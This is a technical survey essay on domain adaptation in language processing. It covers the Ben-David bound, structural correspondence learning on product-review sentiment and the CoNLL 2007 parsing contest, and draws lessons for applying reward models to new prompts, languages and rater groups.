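# What two decades of domain adaptation in language processing suggest about moving reward models to new domains

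## Domain adaptation and reward models

Domain adaptation is the attempt to make a model trained on one kind of data work on another kind, for which labels are scarce. For example, a program that tags words as nouns or verbs may be trained on hand-annotated newspaper articles and then used on medical abstracts, or a spam filter trained on existing users' mail may be used for a new user. Researchers in language and speech processing have worked on such problems since the 1990s, with successes and some recurring failures. Reward models learn from examples which of two answers people prefer, and are then used to train AI systems. They now pose much the same problem, because developers apply them to prompts, languages and users for which nobody collected preferences.

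The source domain is the data that come with labels, and the target domain is the data on which the model has to work. Unsupervised adaptation uses only unlabelled inputs from the target, while supervised adaptation also uses a small number of labelled target examples. Ramponi and Plank (2020), in *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP*, consider the unsupervised setting closer to ordinary practice, since unlabelled text is often plentiful where annotation is slow and expensive. In the supervised setting, as Daumé describes it in *Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* (2007), someone already has a large annotated source corpus and spends a little money annotating a small target one.

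Any result in this field should be compared with two scores. The source-only baseline is the score of a model trained on source data and applied unchanged to the target. The in-domain ceiling is the score of a model trained on labelled target data. When Daumé moved a part-of-speech tagger from the *Wall Street Journal* to biomedical abstracts, the source-only model got 12.02% of the tags wrong and a model trained on the small biomedical set alone got 4.15% wrong, a gap of about eight points for adaptation to close. The ceiling is only a practical limit, since Daumé's own method, which used both sets, got 3.61% wrong. Negative transfer occurs when using source data, or an adaptation method, gives worse target results than leaving it out.

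### Two ways in which domains differ

Researchers use the word "domain" loosely. Ramponi and Plank observe that in language processing it usually means whatever coherent corpus is available, which may differ from other corpora in topic, style, genre or register. Their formal definition covers only inputs, as a space of possible texts and a probability distribution over that space. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, add a labelling function that gives each input its correct label, so two domains can share all their inputs and still differ in how those inputs should be labelled.

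Input shift, also called covariate shift, occurs when the mix of inputs changes but the correct label for each input stays the same. For example, reviewers of kitchen appliances complain about defective lids, while reviewers of novels complain about hackneyed characters. A reader would understand "defective" as a complaint in either kind of review, but a classifier trained on book reviews has had few examples of the word.

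A labelling-rule change is a change in the correct label for the same input. Jiang and Zhai (2007), in *Instance Weighting for Domain Adaptation in NLP*, give the example of a program that looks for people's names. The lower-case word "bush" hardly ever names a person in edited newspaper text, but it very often does in broadcast news transcribed by a speech recogniser that produces no capital letters.

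The remedies differ too. For input shift, Jiang and Zhai show that one can in principle weight each source example by how much more common it is in the target. This requires only unlabelled target data, though the weights are hard to estimate for text. They see no such remedy for a change in the labelling rule, because unlabelled target text cannot show where the labels differ or why. The researcher needs either prior knowledge of the target or some target labels.

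In their example, most of the conflict over "bush" disappears if the program ignores capital letters in both domains, because the name Bush is far more common in the news than the word for a shrub. So whether a difference counts as a changed rule depends partly on the model's input. Where two groups of annotators follow different guidelines, the equivalent change would be to give the model the guidelines along with the text.

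### The Ben-David bound

The best-known theoretical account of when adaptation can work is an inequality. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006), proved a first version, for domains that share one labelling rule. The 2010 paper dropped that restriction and gave the inequality its usual form:

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) \;+\; \lambda$$

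Here $h$ is any model from some chosen family, for instance all linear classifiers over word counts. Its target error $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is the share of target examples it gets wrong, and its source error $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the same for the source. (With finite samples a further term appears, which shrinks as unlabelled data accumulate.)

The divergence $d(S,T)$ compares only the inputs, not their labels. Any two models from the family disagree with each other on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two fractions that any pair of models can produce. Researchers approximate it by training a classifier to tell source texts from target texts. If the classifier does no better than chance, the measured distance is 0, and if it is always right, the distance is 2. Ben-David and colleagues measured a distance of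 1.796 between financial news and biomedical abstracts using the raw word features. Researchers can try to lower this number by training representations in which the domains look alike, but that approach has its own limits.

The remaining term, λ, is the smallest sum of source and target error that any one model in the family can reach. If λ is large, no one model does well on both domains, so low source error is no reason to expect low target error.

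The proof uses the best joint model, $h^*$. On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of the divergence, their disagreement rate on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most half the divergence. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. Adding these terms shows that the target error of $h$ is at most its source error plus half the divergence plus λ, where λ is the sum of the source and target errors of $h^*$.

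This inequality gives a worst-case guarantee, but it predicts actual error poorly. In the 2010 experiments on product reviews, with clothing as the target, the measured distance from books or DVDs was by itself well above one half, so the guarantee was no better than guessing. The real error was much lower, though it did rise with the distance between domains, as the theory predicts.

λ is the awkward term. Ben-David and colleagues treated it as negligible for product reviews, on the sensible ground that a classifier which counts praise as positive and complaints as negative should do well whatever the product. They also conceded that estimating λ in general takes target labels, and that anyone with enough of those would have no need to adapt a source model. A larger family of models does not settle the matter either. It lowers λ, because there are more candidates for the best joint model,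 but it tends to raise the divergence, because there are also more pairs of models that might disagree.

Suppose, for example, that two domains have the same inputs with the same frequencies, but opposite labels on 20% of them. The divergence is zero. On each input where the labels differ, any model must be wrong in one domain or the other, so its source and target errors add up to at least 0.20, and λ is therefore at least 0.20. A model that fits the source perfectly has a target error of exactly 0.20. Another model could split the error evenly, with 0.10 in each domain, but could not reduce the total. No amount of unlabelled data would reveal the problem, because the inputs have the same distribution in both domains and a classifier trained to tell them apart would stay at chance.

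A handful of target labels, however, is usually enough to show that the source rule doesn't always hold in the target domain. If the rule is wrong on 20% of target examples and the labels are clean, the chance that 20 randomly chosen examples all agree with it is 0.8^20, or about 1%.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proved that no algorithm can get round this, and that adaptation can fail even when the labelling rule is the same in both domains. In its example, source inputs sit at the odd positions along a line and target inputs at the even positions between them. The domains look nearly identical to any model that only cuts the line in two. Every source point is labelled 0. The target points might all be 0 or all be 1, and nothing in the learner's data distinguishes these cases, so in at least one of them the learner has at least an even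 chance of getting half or more of the target wrong. A small λ combined with a large divergence gives no guarantee either. The construction is artificial, and the paper grants that adaptation works in practice. When it does, it is because the domains are related in a way that unlabelled data alone could not have confirmed.

### What a reward model learns

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Its training data are preference pairs: a rater reads a prompt $x$ with two responses and picks the better one, $y^+$, over the other, $y^-$. The model is usually a pretrained language model whose final layer now produces a single score $r(x,y)$. To connect scores with choices, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, under which the probability that the rater picks $y^+$ depends only on the difference between the two scores:

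$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Training minimises the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choices raters in fact made:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+) - r(x_i,y_i^-)\big)$$

The loss for a pair of responses is 0.69 when their scores are equal, 0.13 when the one the rater chose scores 2 higher, and 2.13 when the one the rater rejected scores 2 higher, so confident mistakes dominate the loss. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) summarizes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt does not change the loss, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself, and scores for different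 prompts are not comparable without further assumptions.

For the purposes of adaptation, a reward model is a classifier that takes a pair as input and the rater's choice as the label, so the Ben-David bound still applies. If raters in a new domain would reverse 20% of the choices on the same pairs, λ is at least 0.20. The bound covers only how often the model ranks a pair wrongly, not the size of the score gaps, which matters for one of the two uses of a reward model.

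One use of a reward model is to rank candidate answers. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N responses to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score, so only the order of the scores matters. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) measures the benefit as how often the selected response beats an ordinary response from a reference model.

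The other use is to train the language model itself, which is then called the policy. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The gaps between scores now determine how strongly training favours one response over another, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that errors which look minor when the reward model is fitted can grow at this stage. If training goes far enough, true quality may fall while the score keeps rising, which is called overoptimisation.

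### Whose values, and in which domain

The phrase "learned values" is useful for describing a reward model only if it means a fitted proxy for the judgements that some raters made under some instructions. People often speak more broadly of reward models as holding human values, and *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) calls them the most direct and explicit encoding of those values in AI systems. That description is fair as a remark about where to look for values inside an AI system.

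*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) is unusually plain about whose preferences were reflected in InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with a reward model. They were the preferences of the hired labellers, the researchers who wrote the guidelines and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and the customers whose prompts made up the data. The paper does not claim that any of these people were the right source of preferences.

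The resulting models also match some people's opinions better than others'. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) put opinion-survey questions to seven open reward models, turned the scores for the answer options into a distribution of opinions, and compared it with the answers of 60 demographic groups in the United States. The overall closeness of the match depended mostly on the model, but the ranking of the groups was fairly similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The best match was with people from the American South with less formal education. Because the models learned from chatbot answers rather than survey options, the finding is indirect evidence about how they judge ordinary responses. It is still hard to reconcile with the idea that reward models contain a single set of human values.

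A domain for a reward model therefore has more parts than a domain for a part-of-speech tagger. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) treats each preference dataset as a domain with its own prompts, response styles, annotation protocol and accidental quirks. The language and the raters should also count as parts of the domain. New prompts or a new response style are input shift, at least at first. New raters or guidelines can change the labelling rule. A new language may well change both the inputs and the labelling rule, since it usually requires new raters. Response style depends on which model wrote the responses, so training a policy changes the reward model's inputs even if the prompts stay the same.

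In principle, the trick with the capital letters could also work here, since describing the rater group in the prompt turns a change in the rule into a change in the input. Elle tried to steer reward models towards particular groups this way and found that prompting was not enough to overcome the models' existing biases.

Developers reuse reward models across such boundaries mainly because preference labels are expensive and slow to collect, and some require expert raters. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) lists collecting preference annotations efficiently among the central practical difficulties, and describes methods that send raters only the pairs on which the model is least certain. As Le and colleagues point out, supervision may exist for only a few kinds of behaviour, while a deployed reward model has to score whatever prompts it receives.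 It returns a score even for prompts in languages its raters could not read.

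## Sentiment classifiers moved between kinds of products

A sentiment classifier decides whether a text is favourable or unfavourable. Researchers have tested unsupervised adaptation on this task more than on any other, and much of that work builds on a dataset of Amazon reviews from *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders* (Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira, 2007). The reviews cover books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. Those with more than three stars are labelled positive and those with fewer than three negative, while three-star reviews were excluded as too ambiguous. Each product type has 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, plus several thousand unlabelled ones.

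Any product type can be the source and any of the other three the target, which makes twelve pairs. For each pair, an adaptation method gets labelled source reviews and unlabelled reviews from both domains, and is scored by its accuracy on 400 target reviews. In *Domain Adaptation by Constraining Inter-Domain Variability of Latent Feature Representation* (Titov, 2011), the source-only baseline averaged 75.6% over the twelve pairs and the in-domain ceiling 84.6%, a loss of about nine points. Papers on this benchmark usually report what share of that loss a method recovers, so a "36% reduction in error" means a gain of roughly three points of accuracy.

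### Structural correspondence learning

Much of the loss comes from differences in vocabulary. Someone who likes a book may call it "fascinating", while someone who likes a toaster may write that it "works well". A classifier trained only on labelled book reviews has no weight for "works well". Giving more weight to source examples that resemble the target, the remedy Jiang and Zhai describe for input shift, is little use here because there may be no book reviews that contain the phrase. Blitzer, Foster and Kakade (2011), in *Domain Adaptation with Coupled Subspaces*, tried a weighting method on the product reviews and found no consistent improvement over the source-only baseline.

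Structural correspondence learning (SCL) connects such expressions through words that both domains use. *Domain Adaptation with Structural Correspondence Learning* (Blitzer, McDonald and Pereira, 2006) introduced SCL for part-of-speech tagging, and the 2007 paper extended it to sentiment. SCL has four steps.

The researcher begins by choosing pivots, which are words or phrases that are frequent in both domains and behave the same way in both. "Excellent" and "don't buy" are good pivots for reviews. The original algorithm chose pivots mainly by frequency. The 2007 variant, SCL-MI, also required pivots to be informative about the label in the source reviews, as measured by mutual information (MI).

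Next, the algorithm trains one linear classifier per pivot to predict, from the other words in a review, whether the pivot occurs in it. It hides the pivot itself, since otherwise the task would be trivial. This step needs no human labels, because the review already contains the answer, so the algorithm can use all the unlabelled reviews from both domains. In the classifier for "excellent", words that tend to accompany "excellent" get positive weights. "Fascinating" gets one because of the book reviews, and "works well" because of the kitchen reviews. In the classifier for "don't buy", both get negative weights. "Fascinating" and "works well" may never occur in the same review, but their weights are now similar.

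With thousands of pivots there are thousands of weights for each word, so the third step compresses them. The algorithm puts the predictors side by side in a matrix $W$, with a row for each word and a column for each pivot, and computes its singular value decomposition:

$$W = U D V^{\top}, \qquad \theta = \text{the first } h \text{ columns of } U, \text{ transposed}$$

The columns of $U$ are the patterns of weights that account for most of the variation in $W$, in order of importance. In the tagging experiments Blitzer and colleagues kept 25 of them for each type of feature, and found that anything from 20 to 100 gave similar results. A small example with invented weights shows what the compression does:

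| | Predictor of "excellent" | Predictor of "don't buy" | Value in θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "fascinating" (books) | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| "works well" (kitchen) | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| "predictable" (books) | −1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| "leaking" (kitchen) | −1 | 1 | −0.5 |

Here one pattern accounts for the whole matrix, and it puts "fascinating" and "works well" at the same value.

Finally, the algorithm adds the compressed values to each review as extra features, so a review $x$ becomes the vector $(x, \theta x)$. It then trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled source reviews. Book reviews that contain "fascinating" have a higher value on one of these features and are mostly positive, so the classifier gives that feature a positive weight. A kitchen review that contains "works well" has the same value on the feature, so the classifier treats the phrase as praise even though it never occurred in a labelled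 review.

The method depends entirely on which words occur together, so it can mistake topics for opinions. The 2011 paper by Blitzer and colleagues used a close relative of SCL and listed the target-only words and phrases that received the largest weights. When the classifier moved from books to kitchen appliances, the positive list included "super easy" and "works great", and the negative list included "broke" and "bad quality", but also "coffeemaker". When it moved from kitchen appliances to books, the negative list included "religious" and "the publisher". Word co-occurrence cannot separate an expression of dissatisfaction from the name of a product that many customers disliked. Giving "coffeemaker" a negative weight may even improve the score on this test set, but it would make the classifier rate reviews of a good coffeemaker too negatively.

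### The gains, and a way to predict the loss

Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira report that their extended method reduced the error due to adaptation by an average of 46% relative to a supervised baseline and 30% relative to the original SCL. Some of this reduction seems to have come from target labels, since Titov reports a 36% reduction for the best version that didn't use them. That version still scored an average of 5.8 points below the in-domain ceiling.

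Titov got almost the same result with a different method. His model learned a small set of hidden variables from all the reviews, with a penalty on any variable that was active much more often in one domain than in the other. His example is a variable for reliability and warranty service, which helps classify reviews of electronics but is useless for books. Combined with the source-only classifier, the penalised model cut the average loss from 8.9 points to 5.7. The same kind of model without the penalty, used alone, lost 10.6 points, worse than no adaptation. Shared features learned from unlabelled text are therefore not automatically better than the original words.

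The loss also varies by pair. Book and DVD reviews share much of their vocabulary, and so do reviews of electronics and kitchen appliances, but the two groups overlap little. The 2007 paper used a measure of domain similarity that correlated strongly with how well a classifier would transfer. The measure is the classifier-based approximation to the divergence that Ben-David and colleagues had used a year earlier. Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira suggested using it to decide which domains to annotate. Someone who could afford labels for only two of the four product types would do better with books and electronics, for example, than with books and DVDs, because each unlabelled type would then resemble a labelled one. The measure requires no target labels, which also means it cannot detect a change in the labelling rule.

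### One classifier trained on everything

The benchmark usually pairs one source with one target, which is somewhat artificial. A company that wants to classify kitchen reviews and already has labelled reviews of books, DVDs and electronics would presumably use all three. Mansour, Refaei and colleagues (2013), in *Revisiting The Old Kitchen Sink*, tested pooling sources in this way across 27 domains: 25 Amazon product types, hotel reviews and Twitter posts. For each domain, they trained a single ordinary classifier on the other 26 and applied it unchanged.

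This "all-in-one" classifier equalled or beat the in-domain classifier in 13 of the 27 domains, and the overall difference between the two was not statistically significant. It also beat Daumé's method, which uses some target labels, in nearly every domain. But Mansour and colleagues merged the 26 sources into one before applying Daumé's method, to keep the number of features manageable, and they acknowledge that this probably weakened it.

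They also ran their classifiers on the four original product types and compared the results with the published figures for SCL. The "ensemble" in the table combines the predictions of separate classifiers, each trained on one source.

| Accuracy on the target | Books | DVDs | Electronics | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain classifier | 81.5% | 83.0% | 84.5% | 83.5% |
| SCL | 72.8% | 74.6% | 78.4% | 80.8% |
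| SCL-MI | 74.6% | 76.3% | 78.9% | 82.1% |
| All-in-one classifier | 79.0% | 82.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Ensemble | 79.0% | 77.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The all-in-one classifier is well ahead for books and DVDs, about even for electronics, and behind both versions of SCL for kitchen appliances. With 400 test reviews, each pooled score has a standard error of about two points, so the smaller gaps could easily be due to chance.

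More importantly, the all-in-one classifier learns from three source domains, while each SCL classifier learns from one. The SCL figures average over three separate transfers, including difficult ones such as kitchen to books. The all-in-one classifier has three times as many labelled reviews, and they always include the domain most similar to the target. The DVD reviews may account for much of its lead on books. Mansour and colleagues say that no direct comparison is possible. Their result shows that someone who can get labels from several related domains should try pooling them before anything complicated. It doesn't show that pooling is a better algorithm than SCL, which nobody in the comparison ran on the pooled sources.

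The 27-domain test was also easier than the original benchmark because it included only one-star and five-star reviews of products and hotels, and one-star reviews are seldom ambiguous. The in-domain score for kitchen appliances was 93.3% in this test, compared with 83.5% on the original data. Some domains were also tiny. Tools and hardware had only 28 labelled reviews in all, so the perfect scores there are weak evidence.

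Mansour and colleagues then examined a common argument for adaptation, that words change polarity between domains, as "hot" does between food and laptops. They took the 1,000 features most strongly associated with sentiment in each domain and looked at those that recurred in many domains. Very few changed sign. "Waste" was negative in all 20 domains where it was on the list. "Highly" was positive in every one of its 23 domains except tools and hardware, where 28 reviews are too few to establish a reversal. "Refund" was negative everywhere except in gourmet food.

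This is good evidence about general sentiment words, but weaker evidence about words like "hot". A word that is strongly positive in two domains and strongly negative in two others would not recur in enough domains to be noticed. The pooled classifier's success is better evidence that reversals do little damage overall. Missing vocabulary was the more common problem, as two domains shared only about 12% of their features on average. Adding more sources helps with that directly, because a word absent from book reviews may well occur in reviews of toys or cameras.

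### From autoencoders to current language models

Later methods mostly kept SCL's idea of learning shared features from unlabelled text but replaced the linear algebra with neural networks. In 2011 Glorot, Bordes and Bengio used autoencoders, networks that learn to reconstruct a text's features from a corrupted version. To fill in missing words, the network has to learn which words go together. Mansour and colleagues compared their all-in-one classifier with this method using the ratio of target error to in-domain error, where 1 would mean no loss from the move. The best published ratio for the autoencoders was about 1.07, and the all-in-one classifier's was 1.12, so pooling did almost as well as the neural method.

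Ziser and Reichart (2017), in *Neural Structural Correspondence Learning for Domain Adaptation*, combined the two approaches. Their network compresses the non-pivot words of a review into a short code and uses that code to recover the pivots. Ramponi and Plank count it as a weakness that the resulting representation doesn't depend on context, and describe how Ziser and Reichart later moved to a language model that reads words in order. Other researchers applied adversarial training to the same reviews. By 2021 the starting point was usually a pretrained model. One method, UDALM, continued training such a model to fill in hidden words in target reviews while also training it to classify sentiment on labelled source reviews. This clearly resembles SCL's second step, except that any word can serve as a pivot.

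Pretraining does much of what SCL was designed to do. "Fascinating" and "works well" both appear often in the models' training text, so a classifier built on a pretrained model starts with the two already connected. In *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?*, Tran, Lahni and colleagues (2026) measured what adaptation still adds. They kept the pretrained models fixed, trained a small classifier on top of each with labelled Amazon and Yelp reviews, and tested it on film reviews and financial news. On film reviews, adding any combination of three adaptation methods changed each model's score by at most 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, and no combination beat the unadapted classifier. Tran and colleagues note that the pretraining text may have included these well-known film reviews, which would make the transfer look easier than it is.

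The results on financial news were much less clear. They were scored by macro F1, which weights the positive and negative classes equally. With the smallest general model (0.6 billion parameters), the unadapted classifier scored 0.309, and the best combination of adaptation methods raised this to 0.637. But a program that called every sentence positive would have scored about 0.38, so the baseline had more or less collapsed, and part of the gain may just reflect a better balance between positive and negative answers. FinBERT, a model pretrained on financial text, scored 0.902 without adaptation and 0.796 after adversarial training.

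All these figures come from 93 test sentences. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged only 0.421 over three runs without adaptation, and adaptation hardly changed that. Yet it reached 0.944 under a different schedule that adapted it to film reviews first. These results don't justify a rule about model size, but the study gives some reason to doubt that adaptation is harmless when a model already handles the target domain well.

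Unlabelled target text can still help in areas that a model's training covered less well. *RoIt-XMASA* (2026) tested open language models on reviews of books, films and music in Romanian and Italian. One further pass of language-model training on unlabelled reviews improved all of them on average. The largest gain was 5.67 F1 points, for Qwen3-8B on Romanian. The models in both 2026 studies are small by current standards, and the leading models would probably benefit less from extra text.

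### Limits of the benchmark

The four product types are close together, since all the reviews come from one shop, are in one language and were written for the same purpose. Twitter was the most distant domain in the test by Mansour and colleagues, and the all-in-one classifier scored only 68.5% there. The in-domain classifier scored just 72.8%, so the posts were difficult in any case. The Twitter labels were also made differently. Annotators had marked emotions, and Mansour and colleagues counted "fatigue" and "sadness" as negative sentiment. Training on reviews does not particularly prepare a model to group posts about being tired with complaints about a product.

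Balanced classes also make the task easier. Suppose a classifier recognises 80% of positive reviews and 80% of negative ones. On a balanced test set, 80% of the reviews it marks as negative are negative. If nine in ten reviews are positive, as may easily happen in a shop, then out of every 100 reviews it correctly marks 8 as negative and wrongly marks another 18. More than two thirds of the reviews it marks as negative are then positive, even though the vocabulary and the labelling rule have not changed. The benchmark cannot show this problem because every domain in it has the same even split.

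The shared labelling rule helped most in moving classifiers between products. The person who wrote the review also chose the stars, on the same five-point scale for a novel as for a blender. In 2011 Blitzer and colleagues tested whether one model could predict stars for two product types. A model trained on book and kitchen reviews together had a mean squared error of 1.38 on books, against 1.35 for a model trained on books alone, and other pairs gave similar results. In the Ben-David bound, λ therefore adds very little here beyond the errors that in-domain models make anyway. Almost all of the loss from moving a classifier then comes from differences in the inputs, and unlabelled text can repair that kind of loss.

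SCL was invented for an experiment in moving a tagger from newspapers to biomedical abstracts. The annotators of the abstracts used two tags that do not exist in the newspaper data, one for hyphens and one for certain common word endings. These account for 1.8% of the words in the test set, and a tagger trained only on newspapers gets every one of them wrong. SCL raised accuracy from 87.9% to 88.9% without using any labelled biomedical text. A tagger trained on 500 labelled biomedical sentences and no newspaper data reached 94.5%.

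For reward models, the counterpart of the all-in-one classifier is a model trained on every available preference dataset. This is a sensible baseline, and it should help with unfamiliar prompts and response styles for the same reason that toy reviews help with kitchen reviews. But the evidence for pooling comes mostly from labels that meant the same thing in every domain. If 70% of the pooled labels for a pair of answers favour one answer because two groups of raters disagree, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the model gives that answer a 0.7 probability of being preferred. The model then ranks the pair as the larger group would, even for users who share the smaller group's preference. More data with the same mix of raters would make the 0.7 estimate more precise without changing the ranking.

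The field relied heavily on this favourable case partly because customers supply labels for free in the form of star ratings. Mansour and colleagues observed that this also weakens the practical case for adapting sentiment classifiers, since labels are not really scarce. When Ramponi and Plank sorted neural adaptation methods by task in 2020, they found that sentiment was over-represented and that few methods had been tried on a range of tasks. As far as they knew, the neural versions of SCL had been applied only to sentiment.

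Earlier attempts to use SCL for tagging and parsing had given mixed results. Part of the difficulty is choosing pivots. In a review, a word like "excellent" is nearly equivalent to the label, so learning to predict it helps a model predict sentiment. Parsing requires working out which words in a sentence depend on which others, and no single word indicates that. Titov described choosing suitable prediction tasks for parsing as an open problem.

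## The 2007 parsing contest, where the target was labelled by other rules

Dependency parsing means finding each word's head, the word it depends on. In "children read long books", "long" depends on "books", and "children" and "books" both depend on "read". Many parsers also name each relation, such as subject or object. The unlabelled score is the percentage of words given the right head, and the labelled score is the percentage given both the right head and the right relation.

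*The CoNLL 2007 Shared Task on Dependency Parsing* (Nivre, Hall and colleagues, 2007) describes a contest in moving parsers to new domains, held that year by the Conference on Computational Natural Language Learning (CoNLL). Entrants received about 18,600 annotated sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, a large amount of unlabelled text from each target domain, and 200 annotated sentences from biomedical abstracts to use during development. The organisers then scored the parsers on two domains for which entrants had no labels: chemistry abstracts and, optionally, conversations between parents and a child.

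Sagae and Tsujii (2007), in *Dependency Parsing and Domain Adaptation with LR Models and Parser Ensembles*, won with a labelled score of 81.06% on chemistry, compared with their 89.01% on news. Dredze, Blitzer and colleagues (2007), in *Frustratingly Hard Domain Adaptation for Dependency Parsing*, came third with 80.22%, using an unadapted parser. Their unlabelled score was 0.04 points below the winners', a difference of two words in a test set of 5,001. A year later Kawahara and Uchimoto, in *Learning Reliability of Parses for Domain Adaptation of Dependency Parsing*, got an unlabelled score of 83.58% with an unadapted parser of the same type, slightly above the winners' 83.42%. So on the unlabelled score, a good source-only baseline did as well as any adaptation method in the contest.

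### Two ways to annotate a noun phrase

Dredze and colleagues looked for the cause in the 200 biomedical sentences, since these were the only labelled target examples. Their parser found the right head for 90% of words in news it had not seen and for 84% in the biomedical sentences. The error rate rose by 2 to 5 points for verbs, adjectives, prepositions, determiners and conjunctions, by 9 points for nouns and by 23 points for digits. Nouns account for about half of the six-point drop because they make up 33% of the biomedical words, while digits make up less than 4%.

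As a check, Dredze and colleagues gave a simpler parser a feature that marked the correct links between nouns. Its score on biomedical text rose from 78% to 87%, and they concluded that these links caused most of the loss. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the feature supplies correct answers for a common type of link and would presumably raise the score on news too. They don't report its effect on news. The experiment also doesn't show why the parser gets these links wrong.

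One reason is that the annotation guidelines differed. To save work, the newspaper annotators had left noun phrases flat, so in "the New York State Insurance Department" all the other words depend directly on "Department". The biomedical annotators recorded more structure. Given "the detoxication enzyme glutathione transferase P1-1", the parser applied the newspaper rule and attached all the other words to the last one.

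| Word | Head chosen by the parser | Head under the biomedical guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| the | P1-1 | enzyme |
| detoxication | P1-1 | enzyme |
| enzyme | P1-1 | a word outside the phrase |
| glutathione | P1-1 | transferase |
| transferase | P1-1 | P1-1 |
| P1-1 | a word outside the phrase | enzyme |

The parser gets five of the six heads wrong because it follows the rule it learned. Some of the confusion may instead come from missing commas, which are a difference in the input. "Glutathione transferase P1-1" explains which enzyme the writer means, and newspapers usually set off such explanations with commas, as in "Howard Mosher, president and chief executive officer,".

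Unlabelled abstracts could not have corrected the parser, because they show the words of the enzyme's name in order but don't mark each word's head. The abstracts would read the same if the biomedical annotators had followed the newspaper guidelines, so no method could determine from the text alone which guidelines they used. The same kind of conflict can go unnoticed in preference data when two groups of raters work under different instructions.

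In the Ben-David bound, this conflict can appear in λ, the combined error of the best single model for both domains. A parser that uses only the sequence of word classes can't do well on both, because a run of nouns needs one structure in the newspaper and another in the abstract, so λ is large. A parser that also used the words themselves could in principle learn both conventions, because enzyme names hardly ever occur in the *Wall Street Journal*. λ might then be small, but the parser would still need annotated enzyme names to learn the second convention.

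The conversations were a more extreme case. Judged by the text alone, they should have been easy, since only 6% of their words were missing from the training data, compared with 31% for chemistry, and their average sentence was half as long. Attardi, Dell’Orletta and colleagues (2007), in *Multilingual Dependency Parsing and Domain Adaptation using DeSR*, looked through the unlabelled conversations and noticed only one difficulty, clipped forms such as "goin", none of which occurred in the test set. Yet the best unlabelled score was 62.49%, about 21 points below the best score on chemistry. Nivre and colleagues say a major reason was that the annotators of the conversations had followed different rules for main and auxiliary verbs. The organisers knew this and therefore made the test optional.

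The biomedical guidelines also changed the parser's input. Parsers in the contest relied on word-class tags, and the newspaper annotators had tagged about 10% of words as proper nouns. The biomedical annotators tagged the names of genes and proteins as common nouns, so proper nouns almost vanished and every feature that used the proper-noun tag became useless. Dredze and colleagues removed the finer tags to hide the conflicting detail from the model, the remedy that worked for the name "Bush" and capital letters. This lowered accuracy on news and didn't affect accuracy on biomedical text.

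### What the team tried

Dredze and colleagues worked hard on adaptation before submitting an unadapted parser. The table lists their attempts and the effect of each on biomedical text.

| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove features that seemed unlikely to transfer, including most of those for links between nouns | Small gain, only with reduced training data |
| Add features for noun phrases, such as a noun's position and frequency | No gain |
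| Group words into clusters by their neighbours, and use the clusters as features | No gain |
| Use other parsers' predictions as features | No gain, because the predictions were less reliable on the target |
| Bagging: train three parsers on 2,000 random news sentences each, and a final parser on their output for the other 13,000 | No gain, perhaps because the three parsers were too similar |
| Let the learning algorithm tolerate conflicting annotations in the bagged data | No gain |
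| Give more weight to news sentences that resemble the target | No gain |
| Give more weight to words that are frequent in the target | Tiny gains, not statistically significant |
| Keep only the features that occur in the target | No effect |
| Scale each feature by its frequency in the target | Small gains, only with little training data |

None of these methods improved the full parser trained on all the data. The failures fit the diagnosis, since most of the methods reweight source examples or features, and the news annotation has no nested noun phrases to emphasise. But by themselves the failures are weak evidence for it, because an adaptation method can fail for many other reasons.

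Structural correspondence learning did no better. Shimizu and Nakagawa (2007) entered a version, described in *Structural Correspondence Learning for Dependency Parsing*, that scored 71.25% on chemistry, about 12 points below the unadapted parser. It is hard to tell how much of that gap was due to a weaker underlying parser. *Structural Correspondence Learning for Parse Disambiguation* (Plank, 2009) describes the attempt as ending "without any clear conclusions".

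### Unknown words or changed rules

Unknown words are the obvious rival explanation, and the team's figures partly support it. The loss from changing domain was 4% for links between two words that the parser had seen in training, 15% when one of the words was unknown, and 26% when both were. Links with at least one unknown word were about a third of the total, and by these figures they accounted for roughly two thirds of the loss. Dredze and colleagues reply that most of the unknown words were nouns, so the errors on them came from the noun-phrase problem. That may be so, but then both explanations predict errors in the same places, and this breakdown cannot distinguish between them.

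In 2013, Yu, Zhao and Bai separated them in *Learning Domain Differences Automatically for Dependency Parsing Adaptation*. They used Genia, another collection of annotated biomedical abstracts, which is large enough to train a parser on. This gave them an in-domain ceiling. The comparison of 90% with 84% lacks one, because nobody knows whether a parser trained on the contest's biomedical sentences would have reached 90%.

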